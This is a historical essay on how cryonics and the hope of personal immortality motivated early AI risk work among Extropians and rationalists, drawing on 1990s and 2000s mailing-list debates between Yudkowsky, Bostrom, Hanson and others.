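# Personal immortality and cryonics as motives for AI risk work, and their decline

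## Cryonics, life extension and the reasons people give for working on AI risk

AI risk work is research and advocacy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, especially human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In the 1990s and 2000s few people did this work, and many of them also hoped to live for centuries. Some signed contracts to have their bodies or brains frozen at death. From about 2012 a second wave of people came to the work through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, counting everyone's interests equally. They wrote less about their own survival and more about all the people who might ever live.

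Whether the motive changed, or mainly the vocabulary, matters because the motive affects how soon people want superintelligence (AI that far outperforms the best human minds). Someone who wants to live to see the year 3000 has more reason to hurry it than someone thinking about the next million years.

### Cryonics and its price

Cryonics is the preservation of a person's body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of later revival. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved this way. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes a procedure that has hardly changed since the early 1970s. Customers of Alcor, a nonprofit in Arizona, wear a medical bracelet with instructions not to autopsy or embalm the body, and to cool it, inject a blood thinner, keep the blood moving with chest compressions and call Alcor. Alcor's team connects the body to a heart bypass machine, cools it to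 near freezing and replaces the blood with a clear solution, because clots would block the vessels. The team then slowly pumps in a cryoprotectant, a chemical mixture containing antifreeze, to limit damage from ice. The body, or only the head, is finally stored in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, which almost stops decay.

In 2022 Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* set the price at $200,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for the head alone. Of the whole-body price, $115,000 went to a trust for long-term care. The whole-body price has since risen to $220,000. The Cryonics Institute, another American provider, charges its lifetime members $28,000, which does not cover the team that waits at the bedside and starts the cooling. *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, a 2025 comparison of five providers, puts the total with such a team at more than $100,000. In Europe, Tomorrow Biostasis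 charges €50 a month, plus €200,000 at death for the body or €75,000 for the brain.

Life insurance usually covers the high cost of cryonics. For a young, healthy customer of Tomorrow Biostasis, premiums start at about $30 a month, though the cheapest policies run for a fixed term and may end long before the customer dies. A young programmer can afford this, so cost alone does not explain why so few people choose cryonics. Around 500 people worldwide have been frozen, according to Fortune (2024).

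Cryonics depends on a future technology that could revive the people in storage. It would have to repair the freezing damage, cure whatever killed them and reverse ageing, all in tissue that no doctor today could restart. Supporters have mostly hoped for molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines small enough to rebuild cells molecule by molecule. They think these machines can be invented later, as long as the fine structure of the brain, where they believe memory and personality reside, lasts until then.

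Physicians disagree about whether preservation could make revival possible. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, McKenzie (2026) asked 334 US physicians how likely it is that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough neural information for a future revival. The median answer was 25.5%. The chance of actually being revived would be considerably lower, because this estimate ignores late or botched procedures, bankrupt storage companies and the possibility that nobody ever builds the repair technology. About 47% of the physicians found preservation an implausible route to revival, and 28% found it plausible. Those who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, but this may be because people who already like an idea tend to read up on it.

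### Why superintelligence looked like the shortest way

Life extension is research or treatment meant to lengthen human life far beyond its present limit. If it came in time, people would not need cryonics. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently, the expected remaining lifespan would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, compared with about 40 years for the average person alive today.

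Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it continues there. An upload would not age and could be backed up. Uploading would also give cryonics another way to bring people back, since a scanner might read a preserved brain that no doctor could revive. Philosophers have not settled whether the copy would be the same person, or conscious at all.

The singularity is the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond prediction. In *What is the Singularity?*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that superhuman AI would end the human era and that no current model of reality could predict what came after.

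Nanomedicine, rejuvenation and uploading each looked like many decades of work for human scientists, but an AI smarter than those scientists might do all of it quickly. Bostrom still argues this in 2026. He expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously and to produce therapies that restore old people to youthful vigour, with uploading as a more radical possibility. A singularity in 2020 would have come in time to save someone who was forty in 1995, but if it came in 2090, their best hope would have been cryonic preservation.

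The early enthusiasts were therefore in a hurry. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later the best-known early writer on AI risk, announced some new web pages to a mailing list of fellow enthusiasts. His message, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an "Interim Meaning Of Life". Three years later, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program able to redesign itself to become more intelligent, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. Cryonicists were counting on nanotechnology to revive them, but Yudkowsky thought it more likely than any other technology to wipe out the human race, and he set the deadline because of that fear.

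So the first organised work on AI risk began as work to build AI, with the danger coming from elsewhere. In a 2001 message, *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, Yudkowsky listed the opinions he had changed over the years. He had once thought that a friendly superintelligence would take no additional effort to create, but now thought it might.

### Extropians, rationalists and effective altruists

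The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the oldest of these groups to cryonics. In the 1960s Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, wrote *The Prospect of Immortality*, which proposed freezing the dead and considered whether a person might live on in a machine. Hardly anyone volunteered to be frozen, but the idea attracted biologists, space enthusiasts, science fiction writers and computer scientists, who became the core of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

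The Extropians were its Californian branch. They sought unlimited lifespan and growth, and named themselves after "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. Max More, who founded their journal with Tom Morrow, later ran Alcor. Cryonics was close to the centre of the group's interests, and much of the early argument about superintelligence took place on their mailing list.

The rationalists gathered from 2006 around two blogs about clear thinking, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and Yudkowsky wrote for both. Effective altruists arrived a few years later, at first as interested in global poverty as in AI. Many of those who turned to AI did so as longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

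| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Morrow start the journal *Extropy* |
| Around 1990 | The Extropian movement and its mailing list take shape |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and supporters create the Singularity Institute |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute closes; Yudkowsky begins writing on Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| From about 2012 | Effective altruists enter AI risk work in numbers |
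| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |

MIRI provides some continuity, as it still distributes Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper on what a friendly superintelligence should aim at, first published under the Singularity Institute's name. But the dates don't show how the change came about. A movement's stated reasons can shift because its members change their minds, or because newcomers with other reasons come to outnumber older members whose views haven't changed.

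### Four motives behind one word

"Immortality" can stand for at least four reasons to work on AI:

1. *One's own survival.* The person hopes to live through the singularity.
2. *The survival of family and friends.* The person wants a cure to arrive before a parent dies, say.
3. *The survival of everyone now alive.* The person wants to end death from disease and ageing for the whole present population.
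4. *The good of all who may ever live.* The person wants a long and flourishing future for humanity, including generations that do not yet exist.

The line between the last two has a name in moral philosophy. A person-affecting view, in the form Bostrom uses, counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who will exist only if we act in certain ways. (Philosophers use "person-affecting" for a wider family of views, but the narrow sense is the one that matters here.)

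Delay matters much more, relative to extinction, on a person-affecting view than on an impersonal one. Bostrom puts the present death toll at 170,000 people a day. On a person-affecting view, each day's delay of a technology that would have saved them means about that many lives lost, and extinction means about eight billion. On an impersonal view, extinction also means the loss of every later generation, so a few decades of delay can seem a small loss if they make extinction less likely.

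Pure self-interest gives an even stronger reason for speed. If a gamble on AI fails, a selfish person loses only the few decades that ageing would have left them anyway. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept riskier gambles on AI than would be rational for humanity.

The wish to defeat death could be altruistic as well as selfish, since wanting to save one's mother is altruism of a sort and wanting to save six billion strangers certainly is. In *Re: Immortality and Personal Finance*, Yudkowsky (2002) supposed that one person's efforts raise the chance of a successful singularity from 95% to 95.001%. With about six billion people alive, that increase is worth 60,000 lives, a stake far higher than one's own life. The calculation counts only people already alive. An effective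 altruist who later replaced them with all future generations would have shifted concern from existing people to possible ones, without becoming more or less selfish.

The same person can also have both motives. *Nick Bostrom: an introduction*, a draft reading guide to his work posted on the same forum, presents his view that death is a tragedy people have learnt to accept alongside the argument that the future could be huge and therefore matters a great deal. Bostrom can believe both without having to say which one motivates him.

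### Three readings of the change, and what could decide between them

One can read the record in at least three ways:

- *Own survival drove the early work and then faded.* If so, early writers should give their own survival as a reason for the work, and later entrants should seldom do so.
- *The work was altruistic from the start.* In that case the early archives should already contain arguments about everyone's deaths or humanity's future, from people who would have done the same work without expecting to benefit.
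- *The hope of immortality persists under other language.* Then people who argue publicly from the far future should still, in private remarks or personal arrangements, show that they expect or want to live through the singularity.

Different readings may fit different people, and early writings are not always easy to classify. In March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the altruistic argument was only a supplement to a practical one, that without transhuman intelligence soon, "we're dead meat". "We" could mean the people on the mailing list or the species, though his next lines gave odds for humanity as a whole. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) took up the narrower meaning, answering "Not all of us anyway" and proposing a space vehicle to get out of harm's way.

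By 2001 Yudkowsky was citing an end to 150,000 deaths a day as one of the primary moral drivers behind the singularity, and he said this had been constant since he first heard the word. That may be true, but the 1999 message ranks the altruistic case second, and what someone wrote at the time should usually count for more than what they later remember thinking.

Writers also adjust to their readers. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky considered whether to tone down the idea of the singularity to avoid causing panic, and answered "maybe" for introductory pages and print. He was worried about alarming readers rather than seeming selfish, but his answer still shows why an introductory page is a poor guide to what its author cares about most. Altruistic language can also be used to promote a personal benefit. Sparks Brain Preservation, an Oregon nonprofit, offers to preserve a customer's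 brain chemically for $45,000. Its *Services* page calls signing up "a courageous and altruistic decision", then gives the customer's own chance of revival as the most important benefit.

Dave Sill, another correspondent, answered the 60,000-lives argument by claiming that all motivation is ultimately selfish. If that is true by definition, no evidence can distinguish the four motives, because even dying for strangers would count as selfish. A more useful test is to ask what a person would do without one of the motives, such as whether she would keep working on AI if she knew she would die before it could help her.

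Almost nobody has run that test on themselves in public, so the evidence has to be indirect. Mailing-list archives record what people argued before they had reputations to protect, though a few prolific posters wrote most of the material. Essays present people's considered arguments but leave things out. Surveys can show how common a view or a cryonics contract is in a community, as long as the people who answer resemble the people who don't. Because a contract requires money and paperwork, it is good evidence that someone wants to live, but it is little evidence of why they chose their job. Formal models can show what someone with a given motive should do, but not who has that motive. Spending records show what organisations put first, though a grant may reflect the donor's taste or the supply of good applicants.

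Outside scholars can see habits that insiders take for granted, but they also bring their own commitments. Farman regards transhumanism as a project for claiming "techno-libertarian futures", and he writes more about its links with wealth, military power and racial exclusion than about the moral arguments its members made to one another.

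## What Extropians wrote about survival and altruism, 1990 to 2002

The Extropians did much of their arguing by email. The public archive of their mailing list begins in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. For earlier years, historians must rely on the group's manifesto, its journal and press coverage. In June 1999 Yudkowsky mistakenly believed that nobody had kept five years of posts, and he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More reassured him that the list had an archive.

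The surviving record is large but uneven. *Extropians By Subject*, the index to a single month in 2000, lists 1,633 messages. Yudkowsky and Bostrom posted long arguments about superintelligence, so their views are far easier to recover than those of subscribers who seldom wrote. The movement was small. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people who followed the list. At the end of 1999, More (1999) reported in *Extropy Institute needs you!* that almost 1,000 people had a free electronic membership, but that there were fewer paying members than three years before.

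### Cryonics in Extropian life

More wrote the manifesto, *The Extropian Principles*, and kept revising it. In the August 1992 version (reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological dangers), the first principle was to seek "an unlimited lifespan", along with more intelligence, wisdom and personal power. More (1996) kept that phrase and listed immortality among the movement's goals. He proposed biostasis, which means suspending a body by any method until medicine can revive it, as an interim measure, and uploading as a possibility in the long term. More (1998) asked for an "indefinite" lifespan instead and removed the word "immortality" from the list of goals.

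Superintelligence had a much smaller place in the manifesto. In 1996 More included artificial intelligence in a long list of promising technologies. He mentioned the singularity in one sentence, as something that "some of us" expected, and removed that sentence in 1998. For the movement as a whole, then, the wish for a very long life came first, and AI was one of several ways to get it. The manifesto does not discuss human extinction, though More attacked environmentalists for their doomsday predictions.

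It is unclear how many members agreed with all this. The day after More posted the 1996 version, Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, replied under the same title, *The Extropian Principles* (Hanson 1996). He wondered how far people on the list really held "Max's attitudes", and guessed that they mainly shared technical understanding and excitement about the future. He proposed a survey, with a control group of non-Extropians, to find out.

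Cryonics was a larger part of Extropians' daily lives than one would guess from the manifesto alone. According to McClellan, many members came to the movement through it. One of them, Regina Pancake, made props for science fiction films and had signed up with a cryonics company after a car crash. More himself had joined Alcor as an Oxford student, the first person in Europe to do so. Romana Machado, who worked at Apple, published a list of five things anyone could do to fight entropy, and the fifth was to get a cryonics contract. Members said "de-animation" instead of "death" and called putting off the paperwork "cryocrastination".

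McClellan also asked about the environment, and More answered that Extropians had to look after the planet because they planned to live a long time and come back to it: "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about. It's ourselves." The remark was about pollution, and More made it to a journalist who plainly enjoyed the group's oddities, but his reasoning is clear enough. He wanted to protect the far future because he expected to be in it, which is the opposite of the reasoning effective altruists would later give.

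By 1999 some members treated a cryonics contract as a test of sincerity. Den Otter, a frequent poster, called signing up a "must" for any serious Extropian and accepted only poverty as an excuse. Yet in the same exchange he and Scott Badger, another member, admitted they had no idea how many people on the list had signed, and den Otter suggested a poll. Badger had been recommending cryonics for more than a year but was only then filling in the forms himself.

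Hanson did have a cryonics contract. *The chosen, frozen few* (Beam, 1998), a June 1998 newspaper column making fun of cryonicists, quoted Hanson's claim on his website that a few hundred dollars a year bought him a 0.5% chance of living for thousands of "subjective" years. These are years as the person experiences them, and an upload on a fast computer might live through many of them in one calendar year. Copies of Hanson's page from about 1999 and from 2007 or 2008 both put the chance above 5%, ten times higher, so either the newspaper misprinted the figure or Hanson changed his mind after June 1998.

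If "thousands" means 2,000 years, a 0.5% chance adds ten expected years of life and a 5% chance adds a hundred. Somebody who trusts the estimate would think either was well worth the price, so the purchase can be explained without a fervent belief in immortality. We also can't infer much from it about Hanson's other aims. On the same web page he refused to call himself an Extropian, described a "sacred quest" to understand everything and save the world, and recommended a charity that gave $100 loans to poor people starting businesses.

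Beam found 26 well-known technologists, 25 of them men, on a list of people who had arranged to be frozen. One was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said he would need about 500 years to finish some of his projects. He thought cryonics as it then existed was very unlikely to help, but called it "the only game in town". Like Hanson, he signed up knowing that the chance of success was small but the possible benefit was large.

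On 17 December 1999, in a message that Robert Bradbury quoted the next day, Max More told the Extropians' mailing list that he had faced the fact that he might "really and finally die". He suspected that some members were already "utterly convinced" of their immortality, and called that dogma. Bradbury thought More was too gentle. He replied that everyone would die eventually unless they turned themselves into an intelligence spread widely enough across the galaxy to survive local disasters, in which case they might live a trillion years. Another member, Geoff Smith, doubted that any rational person held the view More was attacking. In *Enthusiasm and reason*, More (1999) conceded that he could not recall anyone claiming that immortality was guaranteed, but he worried that enthusiasm slides into unrealistic expectations. As a founder, he would hardly have given this warning if the hope of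 living forever had been rare among members.

### Self-interest was respectable

The group's moral code may have influenced how members described their motives in these messages. More included *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel in praise of self-interest, among the first ten books he recommended to newcomers. In the 1998 manifesto, he called benevolence a virtue, but only as a disposition to be helpful, "not as an obligation to sacrifice our interests". He added that being kind to people makes them more likely to be kind in return.

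Members said openly that they put themselves first. In a December 1998 message quoted in a reply by Yudkowsky (1998), Paul Hughes wrote that between logic and survival he would choose "my survival every time". A few months earlier, another member had argued for a "Singularity Club" to build a superintelligence (SI). He did not trust a nanotechnology company or MIT's laboratories with his life, and wrote, "I want to be there when SI is born, nothing less."

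In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) tried to define a new group, the Singularitarians, as people who want to create greater-than-human intelligence and work to that end. He did not require them to be altruists. A member could be "in it for the godhood", provided he believed that everyone else could have godhood too. Someone who wanted to be the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify. Yudkowsky explained to outsiders that he was taking care not to criticise selfishness because several transhumanist philosophies were selfish "in a foundational sense", which he thought was an overreaction to communism.

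The Extropians gave each other some reason to play down their altruism or restate it as a personal preference. A member who worked on AI mainly to help strangers might well have told the list that he was doing it for himself. An altruistic statement on the list is therefore rather better evidence of motive than the same statement in a fundraising letter, since it was likely to annoy its readers, while a charity gives its supporters some reason to exaggerate their altruism. This applies less to Yudkowsky after July 2000, when he had a nonprofit to support and signed his messages as its research fellow, so his odd remarks from 1998 and 1999 are better evidence of his motives than his later ones.

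### Yudkowsky gives up on surviving

In September 1998 Hanson organised a debate on the singularity. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, thirteen did, and the discussion then moved for two weeks to the Extropians list, where anybody could join in. On the second day there, Yudkowsky's *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) described what he had once hoped for himself.

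As a boy, Yudkowsky read a popular book about transhumanists and wanted to upload himself, walk through the worlds of his favourite novels, build a planet and explore the galaxy "with effective immortality". Vinge had used that phrase in recalling his own youthful wishes. Yudkowsky then found a book of Vinge's in the library, read a paragraph about the singularity, and decided on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life.

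In his first version of the idea, he still expected to survive and become one of the Powers, a name for minds far beyond the human, because he was sure that "the Powers will be ethical". This inference assumes that a sufficiently intelligent mind will find out what is right and act on it, and that what is right includes looking after human beings. Someone who accepts these assumptions has nothing to fear from a superintelligence, however hastily people build it. On this view, the fastest route is also the safest, because all the danger lies in the years before superintelligence arrives, when people might destroy themselves with weapons and many die each year anyway.

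By September 1998 Yudkowsky had given up the last step but kept the others. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms", which he thought efficiency might require. He was willing to accept that his reward might be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race. He reasoned that all previous generations had died too, and that death was no worse because it was now his turn.

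If he had wanted the singularity mainly to live through it, this should have made him less committed. He claimed he would be about as dedicated whatever the odds, from 0% to 90%. Haste still looked safe to him in a peculiar sense, because he thought that although a superintelligence might kill everyone, if it did, that would be the right thing to do.

Yudkowsky was working for whatever turned out to be objectively good, which he believed only a greater mind could discover. This was neither selfishness nor ordinary altruism, since everyone else might die as well and there might be no future human beings to benefit. Some allowance is due because he was still a teenager and the writing was dramatic, but a year later he gave much the same answer in plainer terms. A correspondent had offered him a choice between causing the singularity and dying in it, worth ten "emotional points", and uploading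 to live forever, worth an infinite number. Yudkowsky replied that to him the first was worth 20 points and the second five. He risked nothing by answering, but this was about as direct a test of the personal-survival motive as anyone on the list took.

### December 1998: whether to wait a year

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, did not share this detachment. He and Yudkowsky argued about it for four days in early December 1998. (Each message quotes parts of earlier ones, so lines by one man regularly appear in a message signed by the other.) Yudkowsky had argued that nobody knows what the objective morality is, so the best action is to bring about a singularity and let greater minds work it out.

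Bostrom answered on 4 December that people do know some moral truths, for example that torturing innocent people for a little fun is wrong. He argued that we might therefore also know that those now alive ought to have a chance of surviving into the world after the singularity, which would matter for "when and how hard to push". He felt fairly sure that it would be right to postpone the singularity by one year if that would dramatically increase the chances that "we and all other humans" survive it. He wrote that it would be good if superintelligent posthumans came to exist, but also good if *we* got to become such beings (his emphasis).

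Yudkowsky replied three hours later that if saving the living really was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would see that and do it, so nobody needed to plan for it. He asked whether Bostrom perhaps meant that they should push harder, given that 150,000 people die every day. He offered this consideration on Bostrom's behalf, but his own view was "I don't morally care when the Singularity happens", as long as it happened within a thousand years or so. He thought that after fifteen billion years of cosmic history, a small gain in the chance of a singularity was worth a long wait, and he suspected that the feeling of urgency was a "human perversion".

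Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought that the longer the singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. He would also "personally prefer that my grandparents make it", but he kept that preference separate from the moral argument. A few months later, in lines that den Otter quoted in March 1999, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. His most realistic date for an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence was 2020, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. On his most optimistic schedule, the AI would come in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003.

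Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed that a short delay is worth accepting for a better probability, but Bostrom meant the probability that living people would survive the singularity, and Yudkowsky meant the probability that the singularity would happen at all. In an invented example, waiting a year raises each living person's chance of surviving the singularity from 50% to 70%, but carries a 1% risk that humanity destroys itself in the meantime. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people, or 0.9% of six billion, also die during the year. The chance that someone alive at the start of the year survives still rises from 50% to about 69%, so Bostrom would wait. Yudkowsky would not, because the delay makes the singularity slightly less likely, and he valued it whether or not anyone now living survived it.

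Bostrom's next message disputed the assumption that a superintelligence would be good because it was intelligent. He argued that very intelligent people can be wicked, and that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without caring about it. Its makers should therefore give it strong moral drives and a moral system that values human survival, and they might need to delay a year or two to get this right. He granted that 150,000 deaths a day was a consideration, but said it had to be weighed against all the minds that had ever died or might yet live. His appeal to minds that might yet live is an early example of the reasoning that longtermists later made central, in a debate otherwise about the participants' own survival.

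Yudkowsky (1998) called the proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that people would make mistakes in any set of values they wrote down. As the AI became more intelligent, those mistakes would either cancel out, in which case it would have reached the right answers anyway, or compound. He imagined an AI with too rigid a definition of "human", which kept people alive for trillions of years and forbade them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and he preferred a quick death to that. If the alternative really was extermination, he gave built-in constraints about a 1% chance of leading to paradise instead. He thought delay would always do damage, though how much depended on circumstances. He also considered it immoral, as bad as torturing children to death, to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans and let them upload.

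On 7 December Bostrom (1998) defended his plan. He argued that a superintelligence would be clever enough to understand what people mean by their moral words, so the worst misreadings were unlikely, and that its makers could add safeguards, such as a rule letting humans overrule the other rules by democratic vote. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom wanted to climb aboard early and get into the driver's seat. He conceded that if they got the values wrong, everyone might be done for.

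He also gave up the moral high ground. Even if it were slightly immoral to put a premium on human survival, he thought they should do it, "simply because we want to survive". Yudkowsky was asking them to engineer "our own martyrdom", and he would not vote for that. (He had a moral argument in reserve. If human life turned out to have great value after all, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be a catastrophe, and the universe had enough resources to spare some for human beings.)

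Bostrom appealed to living people's wish to go on living, while Yudkowsky said that survival should not decide the matter. One might expect the opposite from their later reputations, since Bostrom's papers did much to persuade effective altruists to care about the far future, and Yudkowsky went on to write angrily and at length against death. Bostrom was also the one who urged caution. He wanted AI built carefully because he wanted to be alive afterwards, and the wish to survive is a reason to hurry only for someone who thinks delay is the main danger.

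### From haste to Friendly AI

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity. In the announcement, *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he offered to pool their time, brains, influence and money, and named the Extropians list as the new list's parent. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. At some point in these years he stopped believing that a superintelligence would be good without further effort.

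*The Singularitarian Principles* shows Eliezer Yudkowsky's views partway through a change. He dated the text 1 January 2000 and revised it in April 2001, so a given sentence could come from either year. He recalled having been sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical and that its ethics would take the form of kindness and love. He still thought the first claim was probably true, but he now marked the second "unknown". He also allowed that there might be no objective morality to find, in which case he would choose endless growth for every human being as the goal. He wrote that the "invention of Friendly AI" had made things more complicated.

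Friendly AI was his name for an AI whose makers have deliberately designed its goals to be benevolent. The idea follows from the failure of the earlier inference that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truth and act on it. If there is no such truth, or if a mind can know it and not care, then any benevolence the AI has must come from the people who build it, and a careless design could kill everyone.

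This brought him much closer to the plan he had called immoral in 1998, though he kept part of his old objection. He still distrusted a fixed list of human values and wanted a Friendly AI to be at least as good at moral philosophy as its makers, so that it could correct them. He also now thought such an AI might respect individual people's choices.

Yudkowsky described the change in a message of January 2001. Jim Fehlinger had told the list that, in Yudkowsky's view, the fate of humanity was of no consequence so long as it lasted long enough to produce a superintelligence. Dale Johnstone defended Yudkowsky, saying that by "humanity" he must have meant human qualities, not the people now living. Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for putting it perfectly. He then set out the beliefs he had kept, beginning with the 150,000 deaths a day and including the claim that humanity and the singularity had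 no conflict of interest. Among other changes, he wrote, his "default assumption" had moved from objective morality to Friendly AI, and people would now be able to opt out of the singularity, which he had once denied.

Fehlinger's reading fits the late 1990s better. In September 1998 Yudkowsky was willing to accept the deaths of actual people, including his own family, and in December he said that the timing did not matter morally. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a constant wish to stop the daily death toll. His 1998 account of the day he discovered the singularity doesn't mention other people's deaths either. By 2001 he also worked for an institute that asked for donations, which gave him a good reason to prefer the humane account of his motives. But he had written in 1998 that "delay hurts everyone", and as a young man trying to prove that he could face the worst, he may have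 left out his kinder reasons. *The Singularitarian Principles* has a long passage on child abuse, poverty, torture and old age, all of which he was working to end, and there too he wrote that this was how he "got into this in the first place". He probably cared about those deaths early on and for a time thought that he should not let them count.

Despite the new belief, he at first still wanted the singularity to come quickly. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he held that humanity's best chance lay in creating it "as fast as possible", because someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also objected to delay on moral grounds, as he had not in 1998, because it would condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He opposed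 restrictions even on nanotechnology, which he feared most, because he thought a ban would leave it to rogue states and terrorists and would soon spread to AI. In the message of January 2001 he reported that his expected date for the singularity had moved from 2025 to 2008.

Around 2000, Yudkowsky changed his view of what had to be done before the launch. He was still in a hurry, but he now had to solve a problem that he had previously left to the machine. In the 2001 message he gave no reasons for the change, and he returned to the subject in essays after 2002.

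### Sixty thousand lives

In April 2002, Yudkowsky calculated that raising the chance of a successful singularity by 0.001 percentage points was worth 60,000 lives. That figure is correct for a world of six billion people, slightly below the true population, if success would save everyone alive and failure would save no one. An increase from 5% to 5.001% would save as many people in expectation as one from 95% to 95.001%.

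He also gave a second figure, 150,000 deaths per day. At that rate the world loses 60,000 lives in about ten hours, so bringing the singularity forward by ten hours would do as much good as raising its chances by 0.001%. A full percentage point is worth 60 million lives, or 400 days of deaths. Anyone who accepts both figures should therefore be willing to wait up to 400 days for each percentage point of added safety, provided the wait brings no new dangers.

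So concern for the living can be a reason either to hurry or to wait. When Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would automatically be good, he saw no safety benefit in waiting, and more people would die with each day of delay. Once he believed the outcome depended on careful design, he could have concluded that time spent on design could save more people than would die in the meantime, but he did not draw that conclusion in 2002. Bostrom worked out these kinds of trade-offs in later papers.

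Dave Sill, who held that all motivation is selfish, went further and called it irrational, "if not insane", to care more about others than about oneself. Yudkowsky replied that a truly selfish and clever person would keep quiet and let altruistic ideas spread, so that more people would work for his benefit. This argument makes it harder to infer motives from the archive, because it gives egoists a reason to encourage talk of altruism.

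Their argument about risk also leaves motive unclear. Yudkowsky said that he passed up some kinds of fun because they were dangerous, and Sill called that selfish. Yudkowsky answered that an altruist and an egoist would both avoid unnecessary risks, since his body and mind were the only ones he controlled and he could help nobody without them. He was right, so a good deal of behaviour, such as driving carefully or eating well, is consistent with either motive. The same defence could apply to signing up for cryonics, but only if the person expected to be able to help others after revival.

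Yudkowsky was less sure of himself than the numbers make him seem. He told the list that he tried to minimise his attachment to personal gain, and that whenever he imagined a conflict of interest he tried to picture himself doing the altruistic thing, even if this made him less productive. He wrote that this might only be an excuse, and that he might be "still thinking selfishly despite everything". Sill guessed that it was an excuse. Yudkowsky also had not given up on a life of his own after the singularity. Once it had removed the great threats, he expected people's own happiness, and that of their close companions, to need the most care.

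Sill's last objection was that most people are content with the world as it is and don't want anyone to give up his life to save them. Yudkowsky doubted this, but replied that even if 90% of humanity wanted him to stay out of it, the other 10% would be enough of a clientele, "not to mention the (*)illions of sentients who will follow them". The asterisk stood for a number too large to bother specifying, and he didn't include those future minds in his figure of 60,000.

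## Rationalist essays on death and cryonics, from 2000 to 2026

In December 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he fully intended to keep his four grandparents alive. When another subscriber asked whether he wanted this only for his own family, he replied, "No, of course not." He said that the strangers who died every day were as real as the relatives list members had been mourning, but he thought his grandparents would remind readers of the fight better than statistics could. He had made a similar appeal in May 2000, writing "May his death remind us of what we fight for" after the death of Sasha Chislenko, a transhumanist whose work he had read but whom he had never met.

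### The letter about Yehuda

Yudkowsky's younger brother Yehuda died on 1 November 2004, aged nineteen. The Daily Northwestern (2004), his university's student newspaper, described him as a biomedical engineering student who took part enthusiastically in activities ranging from a Jewish band to a political radio show.

Later that month Eliezer Yudkowsky told other transhumanists about Yehuda's death in an open letter. He rejected the comfort that rabbis had offered at the funeral, because he believed that Yehuda had stopped existing. He would no longer boast about keeping his four grandparents alive, since even a successful singularity would come too late for one of the people he loved. A colleague had responded that they would have to work faster, and Yudkowsky wrote that he welcomed only condolences of that kind. He suggested that bereaved transhumanists donate to a charity that fights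 death, either the Singularity Institute or, if they objected to it, the Methuselah Foundation, which supported research on ageing.

Yudkowsky's appeal for donations would have helped his employer, though he also offered readers an alternative. No donation could bring Yehuda back, so Yudkowsky was asking people to turn their grief for him into work for everyone else. He still wanted to hurry, but the work was now designing Friendly AI.

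### "You Only Live Twice"

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating how fast an AI could improve itself on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, but they agreed about cryonics. In *You Only Live Twice* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people are not really dead when doctors and the law give up on them.

Yudkowsky began with people who meant to sign up for cryonics but kept putting it off. A man at a meetup had been waiting until he had enough money. Yudkowsky said that he paid $120 a year to the Cryonics Institute and $180 for life insurance, and the man called his own decision "overdetermined", meaning he had more than enough reason to sign up. About 1,400 people worldwide had signed up. Yudkowsky guessed that at most a quarter of them had systematically rational reasons, and he treated that number as a generous upper limit on how many people can reliably get such easy questions right.

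Den Otter had used cryonics to test an Extropian's sincerity, and Yudkowsky used it to test people's reasoning. The test suited a community worried about AI, because that worry also required acting on an unpopular argument about uncertain odds and very large stakes. But the test is only valid if refusing is a mistake, which the two sides dispute. It would fail people who had examined the odds and declined, and might pass people who signed up to impress Yudkowsky.

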